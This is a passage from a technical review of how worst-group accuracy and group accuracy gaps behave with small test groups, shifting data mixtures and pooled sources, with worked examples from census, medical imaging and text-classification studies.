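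The expected gap grows steadily with the number of groups only if people are divided evenly among them. Five equal groups of 80 patients, all with a true accuracy of 90%, have an expected gap of about 8 points. The three uneven groups at hospital 199 also total 400 patients, but their expected gap is 15 points. A study with few groups can therefore still have a large expected gap if one or two of them are tiny.

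Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, ran into the problem while building test collections for image models. They repainted photographs in different artistic styles, so that each combination of subject and style formed a group. *K* subjects and *K* styles give *K*² groups. To explain why worst-group accuracy fell as *K* grew, they treated the group accuracies as independent draws with the same mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and gave this formula:

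expected lowest accuracy = *μ* − *σ* · √(2 ln *K*²)

The formula is an approximation for very large numbers of groups and exaggerates the drop when there are fewer. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the lowest of 4 groups is on average 1.0 standard deviations below the mean, while the formula gives 1.7. For 64 groups the figures are 2.3 and 2.9, and for 400 groups 3.0 and 3.5. The formula still correctly shows that the drop grows as groups are added, but by less with each one.

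The formula also doesn't show where the differences between groups come from. With more groups, it is more likely that one is truly hard to classify, and also more likely that one scores badly by chance. Marchenko and Somov isolated the effect of chance by taking the model's existing answers on about 5,000 test examples and dividing the examples at random into more and more groups, so that no group was truly harder than another. With all the examples in one group, 17 of 22 prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt, but with ten random groups, none were. The average size of the differences did not change, but the confidence intervals widened roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of groups.

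### Averaging the few worst groups

On some of Mussard and colleagues' smaller datasets, worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero while overall accuracy stayed fairly high. A measure that is close to zero for every version of a model can't help a developer choose between versions. Mussard and colleagues propose top-M worst-group accuracy, the average accuracy of the *M* lowest-scoring groups. They used it only to choose training settings on validation data, and still judged the finished models by worst-group accuracy.

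They compared the two ways of choosing settings on six image datasets, with 50 runs for each setup and *M* = 3. With 64 groups, choosing by the top-3 average gave higher worst-group accuracy on five of the six datasets, by about 1 to 10 points. With 16 groups, it did so on only three. With 64 groups, choosing by overall accuracy also beat choosing by worst-group accuracy on four datasets, although only one of those four differences was clearly larger than its standard error. Choosing by overall accuracy, which ignores groups, should not protect the worst group better than choosing by worst-group accuracy unless worst-group accuracy is very noisy.

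The average of the few lowest group scores is less noisy than the minimum, but it is still biased low. Among 64 groups with the same true accuracy, the lowest score is expected to be about 2.3 standard errors below that accuracy, and the average of the three lowest about 2.0 below. Averaging can also hide a failure. If the three lowest groups score 40%, 80% and 80%, their average is 67%, far above the score of the failing group.

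Marchenko and Somov tested a similar average, taken over the worst quarter of the groups. They looked for differences between prompts on one half of the test data and checked whether those differences held on the other half. On the toxic comments, 69% held for the worst-quarter average and 60% for the minimum. On the ten genres, the figures were 93% and 82%. But on the toxic comments, the smoothed measures ranked the prompts almost exactly as the average over all groups did, so they lost most of their focus on weak groups. Marchenko and Somov conclude that smoothing the minimum does not solve the problem.

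The case for such averages is stronger when there are many groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies tests of whether any group's result differs from the overall average by more than a set amount. It proves that the number of test cases needed grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, and just ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups. If the test instead averages over the worst groups, the number needed grows at most with the square root of the number of groups, which is 32 in this example. However, the test may then pass even when a few groups do badly.

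### Jumps at small sizes

Even for a single group, a small test set causes a problem that the standard error does not describe. A small group has only a few possible scores, so the distribution of its score jumps when one case is added. Suppose a hospital accepts a model for a group only if the model gets at least 90% of the group's test cases right, and the model's true accuracy is exactly 90%. With nine cases, the model must get all nine right, which happens 39% of the time. With ten, it can miss one, and it passes 74% of the time. The chance of passing is 42% with 19 cases and 68% with 20.

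Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, call this effect "jaggedness". They found it strongest in accuracy and other measures that divide a count by the size of the group. Unlike accuracy, other measures can be undefined even in a group that has patients. For instance, the share of deaths that a model predicts correctly has no value in a group where nobody died, which happens in 43% of groups of eight if 10% of patients die.

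Briscoe and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 150 people from groups in census and criminal-justice data. They report that the distortion from small samples is significant below about 50 cases and negligible at about 100. That rule of thumb applies to one group's score, and the worst score and the gap can still be distorted at 100 cases per group. If forty independent groups of 100 cases all have a true accuracy of 90%, the expected gap is still about 13 points.

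Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, also found that a minimum group size of 100 was insufficient in practice. They trained a model to predict which young offenders in Catalonia would offend again and tested it on about 930 people. After they excluded groups with fewer than 100 test cases, 41 overlapping groups remained, defined by sex, age, origin and province. They measured how well the model's predicted risks matched actual outcomes and how well it ranked people by risk. Both measures were so uncertain in the small groups that they could hardly tell whether the model was fair. They conclude that representing every group in the test set is at least as important as representing it in the training set.

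### When the test groups change from split to split

The calculation for hospital 199 assumed exactly 8 and 7 patients in the small groups. But researchers usually split a hospital's records at random into training and test sets, often several times, so the group sizes vary too. In a random test set of 400 from hospital 199, the number of Black patients averages about 6.6 and is often as low as 4 or as high as 9.

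A group's score is noisier when its number of test cases varies between splits, even if the average number stays the same. If the true accuracy is 90% and a group has 7 test cases in every split, the variance of its score is 0.0129. If it has 4 cases in half of the splits and 10 in the other half, the average variance rises to 0.0158, because the small splits add more variance than the large ones remove.

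A test set can also miss a group entirely. About 60% of random test sets of 400 would include none of hospital 199's three Asian patients, so the worst score would be taken over fewer groups. Most of the remaining test sets would include exactly one of these patients, and the group's accuracy would be either 0% or 100%. With a true accuracy of 90%, errors on one or two patients would produce a worst-group accuracy of zero and a gap of at least 90 points in about 3% of all splits.

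The group that comes last can also change. In Marchenko and Somov's test with toxic comments, four of the eight identities came last for at least one prompt. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports similar instability for coverage, the share of cases in which a model's set of candidate answers includes the right one. When each of four groups had its own cutoff, the group that was worst most often was worst in only 30–41% of the evaluations, compared with 25% if all four were worst equally often. The paper therefore reports the worst coverage without naming the group.

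Repeating the split doesn't remove the bias if the researcher takes the worst score in each split and then averages. With three equally good groups of 385, 8 and 7 patients, that average settles at about 82%, and more splits only narrow the error bar around it. If the researcher instead averages each group's accuracy over the splits and then takes the lowest, much of the noise cancels before the minimum is taken. In the example of the two test sets, averaging first gives a worst score of 80% and no gap, while taking the worst score first gives 70% and a gap of 20 points. Two studies that average in different orders can therefore report very different gaps for the same predictions.

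Averaging first is also limited, because all the splits at hospital 199 draw on the same 42 Black patients. If the model happens to do badly on several of them, every split will reflect that, and adding splits won't show how the model would do on other Black patients.

### False trends

The bias would cancel in comparisons between training sets if it were the same for each, but it often changes with the training data and creates false trends. Suppose true accuracy is 90% for group A and 85% for group B regardless of training set size, and B makes up a tenth of all cases. The developer always sets aside a fifth of the records for testing, so the test set grows with the training set.

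| Training records | Test cases in A | Test cases in B | Expected worst score | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90 | 10 | 82.6% | 9.8 points |
| 1,600 | 360 | 40 | 84.4% | 6.3 points |
| 6,400 | 1,440 | 160 | 84.9% | 5.1 points |
| 25,600 | 5,760 | 640 | 85.0% | 5.0 points |

The model did not improve for either group. With the additional data, the measured gap halved and measured worst-group accuracy rose by more than 2 points only because the developer measured the same two accuracies more precisely.

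The opposite can happen when a new source brings new groups into a pooled test set. Suppose the test set has 300 White and 100 Black patients, and the model's true accuracy is 90% for both groups. The expected gap is then 2.8 points. A second hospital adds 8 patients in the category "Other" and 7 Asian patients. Even if the model is also 90% accurate for them, the expected gap rises to about 16 points, and the expected worst score falls from 88.6% to 81.8%. A developer who had also trained the model on that hospital's records would probably attribute the change to the new training data.

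A third false trend comes from following the group that scored worst at the start. With the three equal groups at hospital 199, the worst-scoring group scores about 82% on average. If the developer retrains the model without changing its accuracy and tests it on new patients, the same group will average its true accuracy of 90% and seem to have gained about 8 points.

### Real changes that noise hides

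Suppose that adding data raises true accuracy for Black patients at hospital 199 from 80% to 90%, the same as for the other two groups, so the true gap falls from 10 points to zero. With 385, 8 and 7 test cases in the three groups, the expected measured gap falls only from 19.6 points to 14.9, less than half of the true improvement. The bias is larger when the groups' true accuracies are close together, because more groups can then have the lowest score by chance.

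If the developer tests the old and new models on separate samples of seven Black patients, there is a 45% chance that the measured accuracy for that group does not rise, even though the true accuracy has risen by 10 points.

Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain when a different group becomes the worst. In one of Marchenko and Somov's tests, a model detected toxic comments in six languages and scored lowest on Amharic. A new prompt raised the Amharic score from 72.1% to 78.2%, a significant gain. The German score fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, which was not significant after correcting for the number of languages compared. Because German was now the worst group, worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting the change for the initially worst group alongside the change in worst-group accuracy. Choosing that group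 from the same test data exaggerated its gains by less than 5% here, because each language had about 500 test comments. With seven patients, the exaggeration could be much larger.

Picking the best of many candidates adds an error in the other direction. A hospital might try adding data from each of 11 other hospitals and keep the one that gives the best worst-group accuracy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) includes a short proof that the best of several equally good but noisy results is too high on average, and van Hasselt describes an experiment where picking the best settings gave an estimated error of 41.7% for a classifier whose actual error was 50%. The effect is stronger for worst-group accuracy, because each candidate's score is the minimum of several noisy numbers. Across Marchenko and Somov's three tasks, the gain that chance alone would give the best prompt was about three times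 as large for worst-group accuracy as for accuracy on the whole test. On the toxic comments with eight identities, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst score by 1.9 points. If none of the prompts had been better than the original, the best would still have shown an apparent gain of 2.7 points on average.

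## Experiments that control which groups and sources are in the training set

Adding a source changes both the size and the make-up of a training set, but an experimenter who starts with a large collection of labeled cases can change each separately. The simplest design keeps the training set's size fixed and varies only each group's share.

### Changing a group's share

In 2021, Rolf and colleagues varied the share of each group in the training set, using five datasets that were each divided into two groups. They set the size of each training set to the number of cases available from the smaller group, so that either group could make up anywhere from 0 to 100% of it. They repeated the procedure ten times.

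| Collection | What the model predicts | Groups | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether a pictured thing moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients under 55, patients 55 or over | 4,092 | 2,390 |
| Goodreads | The rating that goes with a book review | History, fantasy | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Mooc | Whether a student earns a course certificate | Lower, higher education | 3,897 | 6,032 |
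| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 | 16,281 |

Rolf and colleagues used models typical of the time. They trained a small image network on the pictures, logistic regression on the reviews, and random forests, which average many decision trees, on Mooc and Adult. They measured accuracy only for CIFAR-4 and Adult. For ISIC and Mooc they used the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For Goodreads they used the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

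The overall results barely changed over a wide middle range of each group's share of the training set, while the results for the separate groups could change considerably. The overall error rose sharply only near the ends of the range, when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training pictures on CIFAR-4, and when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% on ISIC. A developer who can choose the shares can therefore often help the worse-served group with little loss in overall performance.

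Changing the training procedure helped less. Rolf and colleagues tried giving more weight to cases from a scarce group and, for the image tasks, training directly to reduce the worst group's loss. These methods helped most when a group was nearly absent, and the benefit shrank as the groups' shares of the training set approached their best values. On Goodreads, weighting made the results worse.

They also fitted their formula, with its group term, shared term and floor, to runs that varied both a group's number of cases and the total. The fitted curves followed the main trends and showed large differences between the datasets. On CIFAR-4 the shared term was practically zero, so adding pictures of vehicles did not measurably help the model on animals. On ISIC, adding images of younger patients did not help the model on older patients, although its performance on younger patients did improve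 with the total number of cases. In the three datasets without images, the shared term had a larger constant than the group term.

The fitted constants are uncertain. For men in the Adult data, the fit gives a floor of 0.16, an error that no amount of data would remove. For women it gives a floor of zero and a group term with an exponent of 0.018. Ten times as many women would shrink that term by only about 4%, so over any realistic range it looks the same as a floor. The women's floor and the constant of their group term both have standard deviations of about 0.05, and that constant is only 0.078. The data are therefore compatible with an error for women that would eventually vanish and with one that would hardly fall at all.

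Rolf and colleagues used the Goodreads reviews to simulate a developer using the formula to decide what data to collect. They fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre, calculated the split that should minimize the worse genre's error, and drew a new training set with that split. On average, this gave a lower worst-group error than equal shares or population shares, and the overall error did not rise. But across the ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% when the new training set had 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% when it had 40,000. A developer has only one pilot, so the recommendation for a training set much larger than the pilot is unreliable.

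More recent work suggests that for many groups, the share of the training data hardly matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on a random sample, then fine-tuned them on new data. For each pair of groups, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They used four datasets: handwritten digits that they had colored red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments to be classified as toxic or not. Each result is the average of nine runs, from three starting models and three random draws of the data.

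They summarized each pair of groups by the slope of a straight line, which is the change in a group's accuracy as its share goes from 0 to 100%, averaged over the two groups. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14. The table gives some of them in percentage points, for models in which fine-tuning changed the whole network.

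| Collection (test cases) | What defines the two groups | Change in accuracy, 0% to 100% share |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (26,590) | Random split | 0.0 points |
| | Race | −0.3 |
| | Sex | 0.4 |
| | Age | 0.9 |
| | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| Skin lesions (1,000) | Random split | −1.0 |
| | Age | 4.9 |
| | Sex | 5.8 |
| | Collection the image came from | 12.9 |
| Online comments (12,243) | Random split | 0.8 |
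| | Comment mentions gender | 2.3 |
| | Comment mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 |

The random splits serve as a check, because a model should not require separate training data for a random half of the cases. Their slope was zero on the X-rays and −1.0 on the skin lesions, which had far fewer test images, so a slope of about a point on the skin lesions is not evidence of an effect. The slopes for race and sex on the X-rays were just as small. A model fine-tuned without any X-rays of women did about as well on women as one fine-tuned only on women. The slope was steepest for a pair of skin-image sources, where the model did much worse on images from collections absent from its fine-tuning data.

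Alloula and colleagues also tried the formula from Rolf and colleagues and found the fits unstable. For one sex in the X-ray data, the estimated constant of the shared term was about 3,100, with a standard deviation of about 13,700. They attribute this partly to groups whose accuracy does not change with their share of the training data, which leaves the formula no trend to fit. Their straight-line fits are more stable but understate how fast the loss changes near the ends of the range. The loss changed about twice as fast between 0 and 10% and between 90 and 100% as over the whole range.

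### Why the share matters for some groups

Alloula and colleagues tested three familiar explanations for why extra data helps some groups more than others: the group was rare in the original training data, the model did poorly on it, or positive cases were unusually common or rare in it. On the skin lesions, none of these predicted which groups would benefit. On the comments, the group's initial accuracy and its share of positive cases both predicted the benefit very well, with correlations of 0.93 and −0.95. On the X-rays, only initial accuracy had a significant correlation, of 0.52.

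Alloula and colleagues explain their results with what they call the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, and its last layer makes the prediction from that list. According to the hypothesis, if two groups have very similar lists, whatever the last layer learns from one group also works for the other, so the share of each group in the data doesn't matter. If the lists differ, the last layer needs examples of both groups.

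They measure separation with the total variation distance, the largest difference between two groups' chances of falling in any one region of the space of lists. It ranges from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap. They compare only cases with the same correct answer, so that a difference in disease rates does not count as separation.

For models that differ only in the last layer, they prove a limit on the effect of changing the shares. Suppose the distance between the two groups is at most *ε*. Each group's lists are then also within *ε* of the lists for everybody, so any last layer has an accuracy on each group within *ε* of its overall accuracy. Two last layers that learned from different mixes each have this property, and so

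change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2*ε* + change in overall accuracy

A small *ε* guarantees that the shares matter little, but a large *ε* does not show that they matter. The limit is also loose. For handwritten digits, the distance between low and high digits was 0.17. The distance between red and green digits was about half that, close to the distance for a random split. With *ε* at 0.17, the limit allows accuracy on low digits to change by 34 points even if overall accuracy stays the same.

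The experiments support a broader claim than the theorem proves. In all three real datasets, pairs of groups with more separation had steeper slopes. The correlation between separation and slope was between 0.33 and 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. They found the same pattern in two large X-ray models that other teams had trained on over a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data for these models by view or scanner type raised average group accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by sex or race barely changed it.

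The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is weaker. In one test, a penalty added during training reduced the separation by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This change is in the expected direction but is no larger than the slope of a random split on the skin lesions. The distance is also hard to measure for small groups, because estimates from few cases are too high on average. A rare group can therefore look separate only because it is rare, and the smallest skin-lesion group had only 60 images. Above all, these experiments redistribute a fixed number of cases, whereas a hospital that adds a second hospital's records has more cases.

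### Adding California to South Dakota

Shen and colleagues tested that case in 2024 with data from US census surveys. The models predicted whether a person's income was above a set level from other details about them. The groups were races and the sources were states. In the sequential runs, the training set grew to 4,000 people from South Dakota, then to 16,000 as 12,000 people from California were added. The reference test set contained only South Dakotans. Shen and colleagues repeated the runs five times with five kinds of model.

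Accuracy rose with more data, both overall and for the worst group, as long as all the data came from South Dakota. Adding data from California reversed this for four of the five models. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 people, next to the change on a pooled test set.

| Model | Reference test set: overall | Reference test set: worst group | Pooled test set: overall |
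|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −2.5 | −3.5 | +1.6 |
| Gradient boosting | −2.6 | −2.3 | +1.3 |
| Nearest neighbors | −3.5 | −2.3 | not given |
| Neural network | −2.7 | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| XGBoost | no significant drop | no significant drop | +1.0 |

The same models got worse for South Dakotans but better for the pooled population. XGBoost is a kind of gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, so the type of model alone does not explain why its performance did not drop.

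In the fixed-mixture runs, every training set was one quarter South Dakotan and three quarters Californian. Accuracy on South Dakotans rose steadily for all five models as the training set grew from 4,000 to 16,000, for instance by 1.5 points for nearest neighbors and 1.8 for XGBoost. Worst-group accuracy also rose.

Both kinds of run end with 4,000 South Dakotans and 12,000 Californians, so on average they should end at the same accuracy. For nearest neighbors, growing the training set from 4,000 to 16,000 people raised accuracy by 1.5 points when the initial set was mixed and lowered it by 3.5 when the initial set was all South Dakotan. At 4,000 people, replacing three quarters of the South Dakotans with Californians must therefore have lowered accuracy by about 5 points, of which quadrupling the data recovered only 1.5. For XGBoost, the replacement lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points,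 and the extra data recovered nearly all of it. *When More is Less* reports a similar check, in which adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of its tasks, and in 51% when the training set stayed the same size.

California was an arbitrary choice, and adding data from other states worked better. Louisiana's data helped South Dakotans as much as a mixture from nearby states such as Nebraska and Iowa. Data from South Dakota itself in later years helped most, but only slightly more than Louisiana's. Geographic distance was a poor predictor of a state's effect, and the increase in Kullback–Leibler divergence was a better one. For all five models, states that raised the divergence more also lowered accuracy more, although XGBoost lost about a tenth as much accuracy as the others.

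*Predicting data value before collection* (2025) trained random forests to predict income across the United States with data from only five large states. Training on equal numbers of people from each state tended to give a lower error than training on any single state, and a mixture that the paper's method chose without using anyone's income gave a much lower error still. These errors are for the whole population, so they don't show how mixing states affected the worst-served group.

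### Why the gap did not move

Worst-group accuracy fell by 2.3 to 3.5 points in the sequential runs and rose in the fixed-mixture runs, but Shen and colleagues found no significant change in the gap between races in either case. They attribute this to the high variance in the sizes of the best and worst groups in the test set.

Noise from small groups is plausible here. Suppose the best and worst groups each have 50 test cases and true accuracies of 85% and 70%. The standard error of the gap is then 8.2 points in one trial and 3.7 points for the average of five independent trials. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side rather than the usual 1.96, or about 10 points. A 3-point change would not be detectable unless testing both models on the same people cancelled much of the noise. The upward bias of the gap can also hide part of a real change.

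But variation in the sizes is only a small part of this. In the earlier example of a group with seven test cases on average, it raised the variance of the score by only about a fifth. The explanation also has to fit the result for the worst group, whose accuracy is one of the two that define the gap. In the same example, the interval for the worst group would extend 8 points either way, so a drop of 2.3 points would be hard to detect. Since Shen and colleagues did find significant drops, either their worst group was larger or the comparison on the same people removed much of the noise. In either case, most of the noise in the gap would have to come from the best group, which could happen if that group was tiny and got a high score by luck.

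It is also possible that the gap stayed about the same. Most South Dakotans are White, so overall accuracy mostly reflects accuracy for White residents. If the best group's accuracy changed as much as overall accuracy did, the figures in the table imply that the gap grew by 1.0 point for logistic regression, shrank by 0.3 for gradient boosting and by 1.2 for nearest neighbors, and did not change for the neural network. The Californian data would then have lowered accuracy about equally for all South Dakotans. Even with an unchanged gap, the worst-served group lost two or three points of accuracy.

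Five trials are enough to show that the drop in overall accuracy is larger than the usual variation between runs, but they are few for detecting subtler effects. If adding data made no difference, all five trials would still move in the same direction one time in 16, so the direction alone cannot be significant at the usual 5% level. The agreement of four models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were trained on data from the same two states, South Dakota and California. Repeating the draw from these states cannot show what would happen with another pair.

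A larger training set can widen or narrow the accuracy gap between groups, and both outcomes fit the learning curves. According to Shen and colleagues, earlier experiments on census data found that the gap can widen as the training set grows, even while overall accuracy improves. In their own runs, adding more South Dakotans lowered XGBoost's gap from 17.0 to 13.6 points and had little effect on the gaps of some other models.

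### Reviews and hospital admissions

Shen and colleagues repeated the sequential design on two other collections. With Yelp reviews, the model predicted the star rating, the training data came first from New Jersey and then from Pennsylvania, and the groups were restaurant categories. With MIMIC-IV, it predicted whether a patient would be readmitted, the training data came first from urgent admissions and then from emergency admissions, and the groups were races. In both, after the second source was added, accuracy dipped on the reference test set and rose on the pooled test set, as it had with the census data.

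Tan and colleagues used MIMIC-IV again in 2026, this time to predict deaths in hospital. They treated elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources and reported the change in accuracy for each race. Adding emergency admissions to a model for urgent ones hardly changed overall accuracy, but accuracy rose by 1.6 points for White patients and fell by 4.2 points for Black patients and 1.8 points for Hispanic patients.

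The groups are too small to show that one gained at the expense of others. The urgent source has 746 admissions, including 17 of Black patients and 16 of Hispanic patients. One changed prediction among the 17 Black patients moves their accuracy by 5.9 points, so an average drop of 4.2 points corresponds to less than one patient. Tan and colleagues also discuss a decline of 1.1 points for Hispanic patients after elective admissions were added, which corresponds to about a sixth of a patient. The gain for White patients corresponds to about six of 383 patients. Even adding more urgent admissions, which should be harmless, appeared to lower accuracy for Black patients by 1.2 points.

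### When one source's data harm another group

The clearest evidence that added data can harm a group comes from experiments with larger test sets. Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Striving for data-model efficiency*, call it a negative data externality when adding randomly drawn cases from some source raises a group's expected loss. They point out that a developer can then train a second model without the added cases and use it only for that group. The group's expected loss falls by at least as much as the extra data raised it, and predictions for everyone else stay the same. This requires knowing each person's group when the model makes its prediction.

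They describe two ways the harm can arise, using invented data in which the outcome depends on one variable through a straight line. In the first, the lines for groups A and B have the same slope but different heights, and the model allows only one height for both. The more data points come from B, the further they pull the fitted line from A's and the greater the harm to A. In the second, both groups have the same line, but B's outcomes are much noisier. Adding a small or moderate number of data points from B makes the fitted line less precise for A, but adding a very large number, 100,000 or more in the invented data, makes it more precise.

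If the heights differ, the model needs a separate height for each group. If only the noise differs, it is better to give B's cases less weight than to train separate models, because a separate model for A would lose the benefit of the data from a large B.

With real data, they trained a simple linear model to predict whether a Goodreads review gave five stars. They drew training sets of many sizes from 400,000 reviews, half of history books and half of fantasy, and measured the AUC for each genre over ten draws. As with the shared average, reviews from the other genre helped when a genre had few of its own, but once it had plenty, more of them tended to lower its AUC slightly. Sometimes a genre's AUC rose and then fell as reviews from the other genre were added, so its best training set included a moderate number of them.

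Using a more powerful model does not reliably prevent extra training data from hurting performance on a group. One study fine-tuned miniature versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognize toxic comments, and looked at comments that mention women, men, Christians or Muslims. Training on comments from the rest of the collection could lower the AUC for these groups. The harm was sometimes smaller in larger models, but adding layers increased it for comments about women and about Muslims, even though deeper models tended to be better overall. Even the largest of these models is tiny compared with the language models of 2026, so the result may not carry over to them.

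Sources in which every case has the same label seem to be especially risky. The 2021 experiments by Rolf and colleagues used ISIC skin images from several studies. The largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of SONIC's images were benign. When the researchers left SONIC out, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, although the training set shrank by more than 40%. Their formula rules out such an improvement.

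*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) found a much larger loss. It compares a model trained only on images from one breast-cancer screening collection with models whose training set also included abnormal cases from one or two outside collections. On test images from the screening collection, the AUC was 0.737 without outside data, 0.644 and 0.640 with one outside collection, and 0.620 with both. All three drops were statistically significant. If every image from a source is abnormal, a model can do well in training by recognizing the source, which does not help when all the test images come from the same source. The AUCs are for all the screening images together, so they do not show whether performance fell more for some groups of women than for others.

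## Pooling chest X-rays from two hospitals

In *When More is Less*, Compton and colleagues measured accuracy for separate groups of patients after adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training data. They treated four public collections of frontal chest X-rays as four hospitals: MIMIC-CXR (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000) and NIH (113,000) from the United States, and PadChest (100,000) from Spain. They trained a standard image network of the time to answer one yes-or-no question per image. There were nine such questions. Seven were about single diseases, and the other two were whether the patient had any of the seven and whether the image carried the label "No Finding".

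For each question, they trained one network on one hospital's X-rays and another on that hospital's X-rays plus a second hospital's, with three random seeds each. The four hospitals form 12 ordered pairs, since adding NIH to MIMIC is a different test from adding MIMIC to NIH. Across nine questions, this gives 108 comparisons.

They tested both networks on the same images from both hospitals and divided the images into four groups by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease. Accuracy is the share of patients the network detects in the groups with the disease, and the share it correctly clears in the groups without it.

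This design favors adding data, because the single-hospital network never trained on images from the second hospital. Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). Adding NIH lowered it in 16 of 27 comparisons, PadChest in 12, CheXpert in 10 and MIMIC in 9. When the training set was held at the first hospital's size, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so some of the benefit of adding a second hospital came from having more images.

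The study's code (*ood-generalization*, posted by the GitHub account basedrhys) draws equal-sized batches from each hospital at every training step, so a small hospital counts as much as a large one. Adding PadChest to MIMIC therefore changes the training mixture from all MIMIC to half MIMIC and half PadChest, although PadChest has well under half as many images.

### How the hospital becomes a clue

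The share of images with each disease, given in the table, differs greatly between the hospitals. The last column estimates the number of positive test images from the hospital with the fewest, given that a tenth of each collection went into the test set.

| Disease | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest | Fewest positive test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.82% | 2.43% | 1.31% | 4.84% | 148 (NIH) |
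| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.05% | 12.38% | 2.51% | 9.15% | 284 (NIH) |
| Edema | 11.83% | 26.01% | 2.11% | 1.23% | 123 (PadChest) |
| Effusion | 23.18% | 40.28% | 11.94% | 5.99% | 599 (PadChest) |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 20.11% | 15.47% | 10.33% | 5.50% | 550 (PadChest) |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 4.19% | 9.25% | 4.66% | 0.31% | 31 (PadChest) |
| Consolidation | 4.67% | 6.81% | 4.19% | 1.56% | 156 (PadChest) |

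Some of these differences come from the patients. MIMIC focuses on intensive care, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tubes, drains and ventilators are often visible in its images. Others may come from labeling, since the collections used different automated methods to extract labels from radiology reports.

When a developer pools MIMIC and NIH, an image from MIMIC is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from NIH. Within either hospital, knowing the hospital doesn't help identify which patients are sick. A network can use the difference between hospitals only if the hospital can be identified from the image, and there is plenty of evidence that it can. Compton and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the hospital from the internal representations of 90 disease networks. It succeeded almost perfectly,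 even for hospitals absent from a network's training data, while the same representations gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. An 8-by-8-pixel patch from the center of the image was enough to distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest 99.6% of the time.

Later studies also found that networks can identify where an X-ray came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify the source of images from the same four collections. The best network reached an F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) of 99% even when they removed everything except the lungs and heart, and 89% when they kept only the outlines of the organs. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) tested large networks pretrained on medical data. A linear classifier on their representations identified the correct institution out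 of 37 for 47% of the X-rays, compared with about 3% for guessing evenly, and the correct scanner manufacturer out of 15 for 86%.

Bayes' rule shows how the clue changes a prediction. Suppose an X-ray shows shadows that are 25 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At MIMIC, the odds of pneumonia before looking at the image are 0.073 to 1. Multiplying by 25 gives 1.83 to 1, a probability of 65%. At NIH, the odds rise from 0.013 to 1 to 0.33 to 1, a probability of 25%. A network trained only on MIMIC would give such an image 65% at either hospital and, with a cutoff of 50%, would detect the disease in both. If a network trained on both hospitals has learned to recognize NIH images, it would give the NIH image 25% and miss the disease.

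Compton and colleagues divide the test cases by whether a rule based only on the hospital would classify them correctly. Here, the shortcut group, which the rule gets right, contains the MIMIC patients with pneumonia and the NIH patients without it. The leftover group contains the MIMIC patients without pneumonia and the NIH patients with it. If a network starts to use the hospital as a clue, its accuracy should rise in the shortcut group and fall in the leftover group. Learning to read the lungs better should not lower its accuracy in either group.

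Of the 47 comparisons in which worst-group accuracy fell, 37 showed this pattern. In 44 of the 47, the worst group of the two-hospital network belonged to the leftover group. When worst-group accuracy falls, the new worst group must have lost accuracy, because its score is below every old score. Some loss among the leftover cases was therefore certain in those 44 comparisons, and the informative half of the test is the rise in the shortcut group. The worst group also belonged to the leftover group in 48 of the 61 comparisons where adding data helped, so this alone doesn't show harm.

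As further evidence, the drop tended to be larger when the disease was rarer at the second hospital than at the first. A linear regression on the ratio of the two prevalences, the disease, and their interaction gave predictions that correlated at 0.57 with the actual changes. The regression has 18 coefficients, so if Compton and colleagues fitted and checked it on the same 108 results, noise alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.40. In that case, the relationship is real but weaker than 0.57 suggests.

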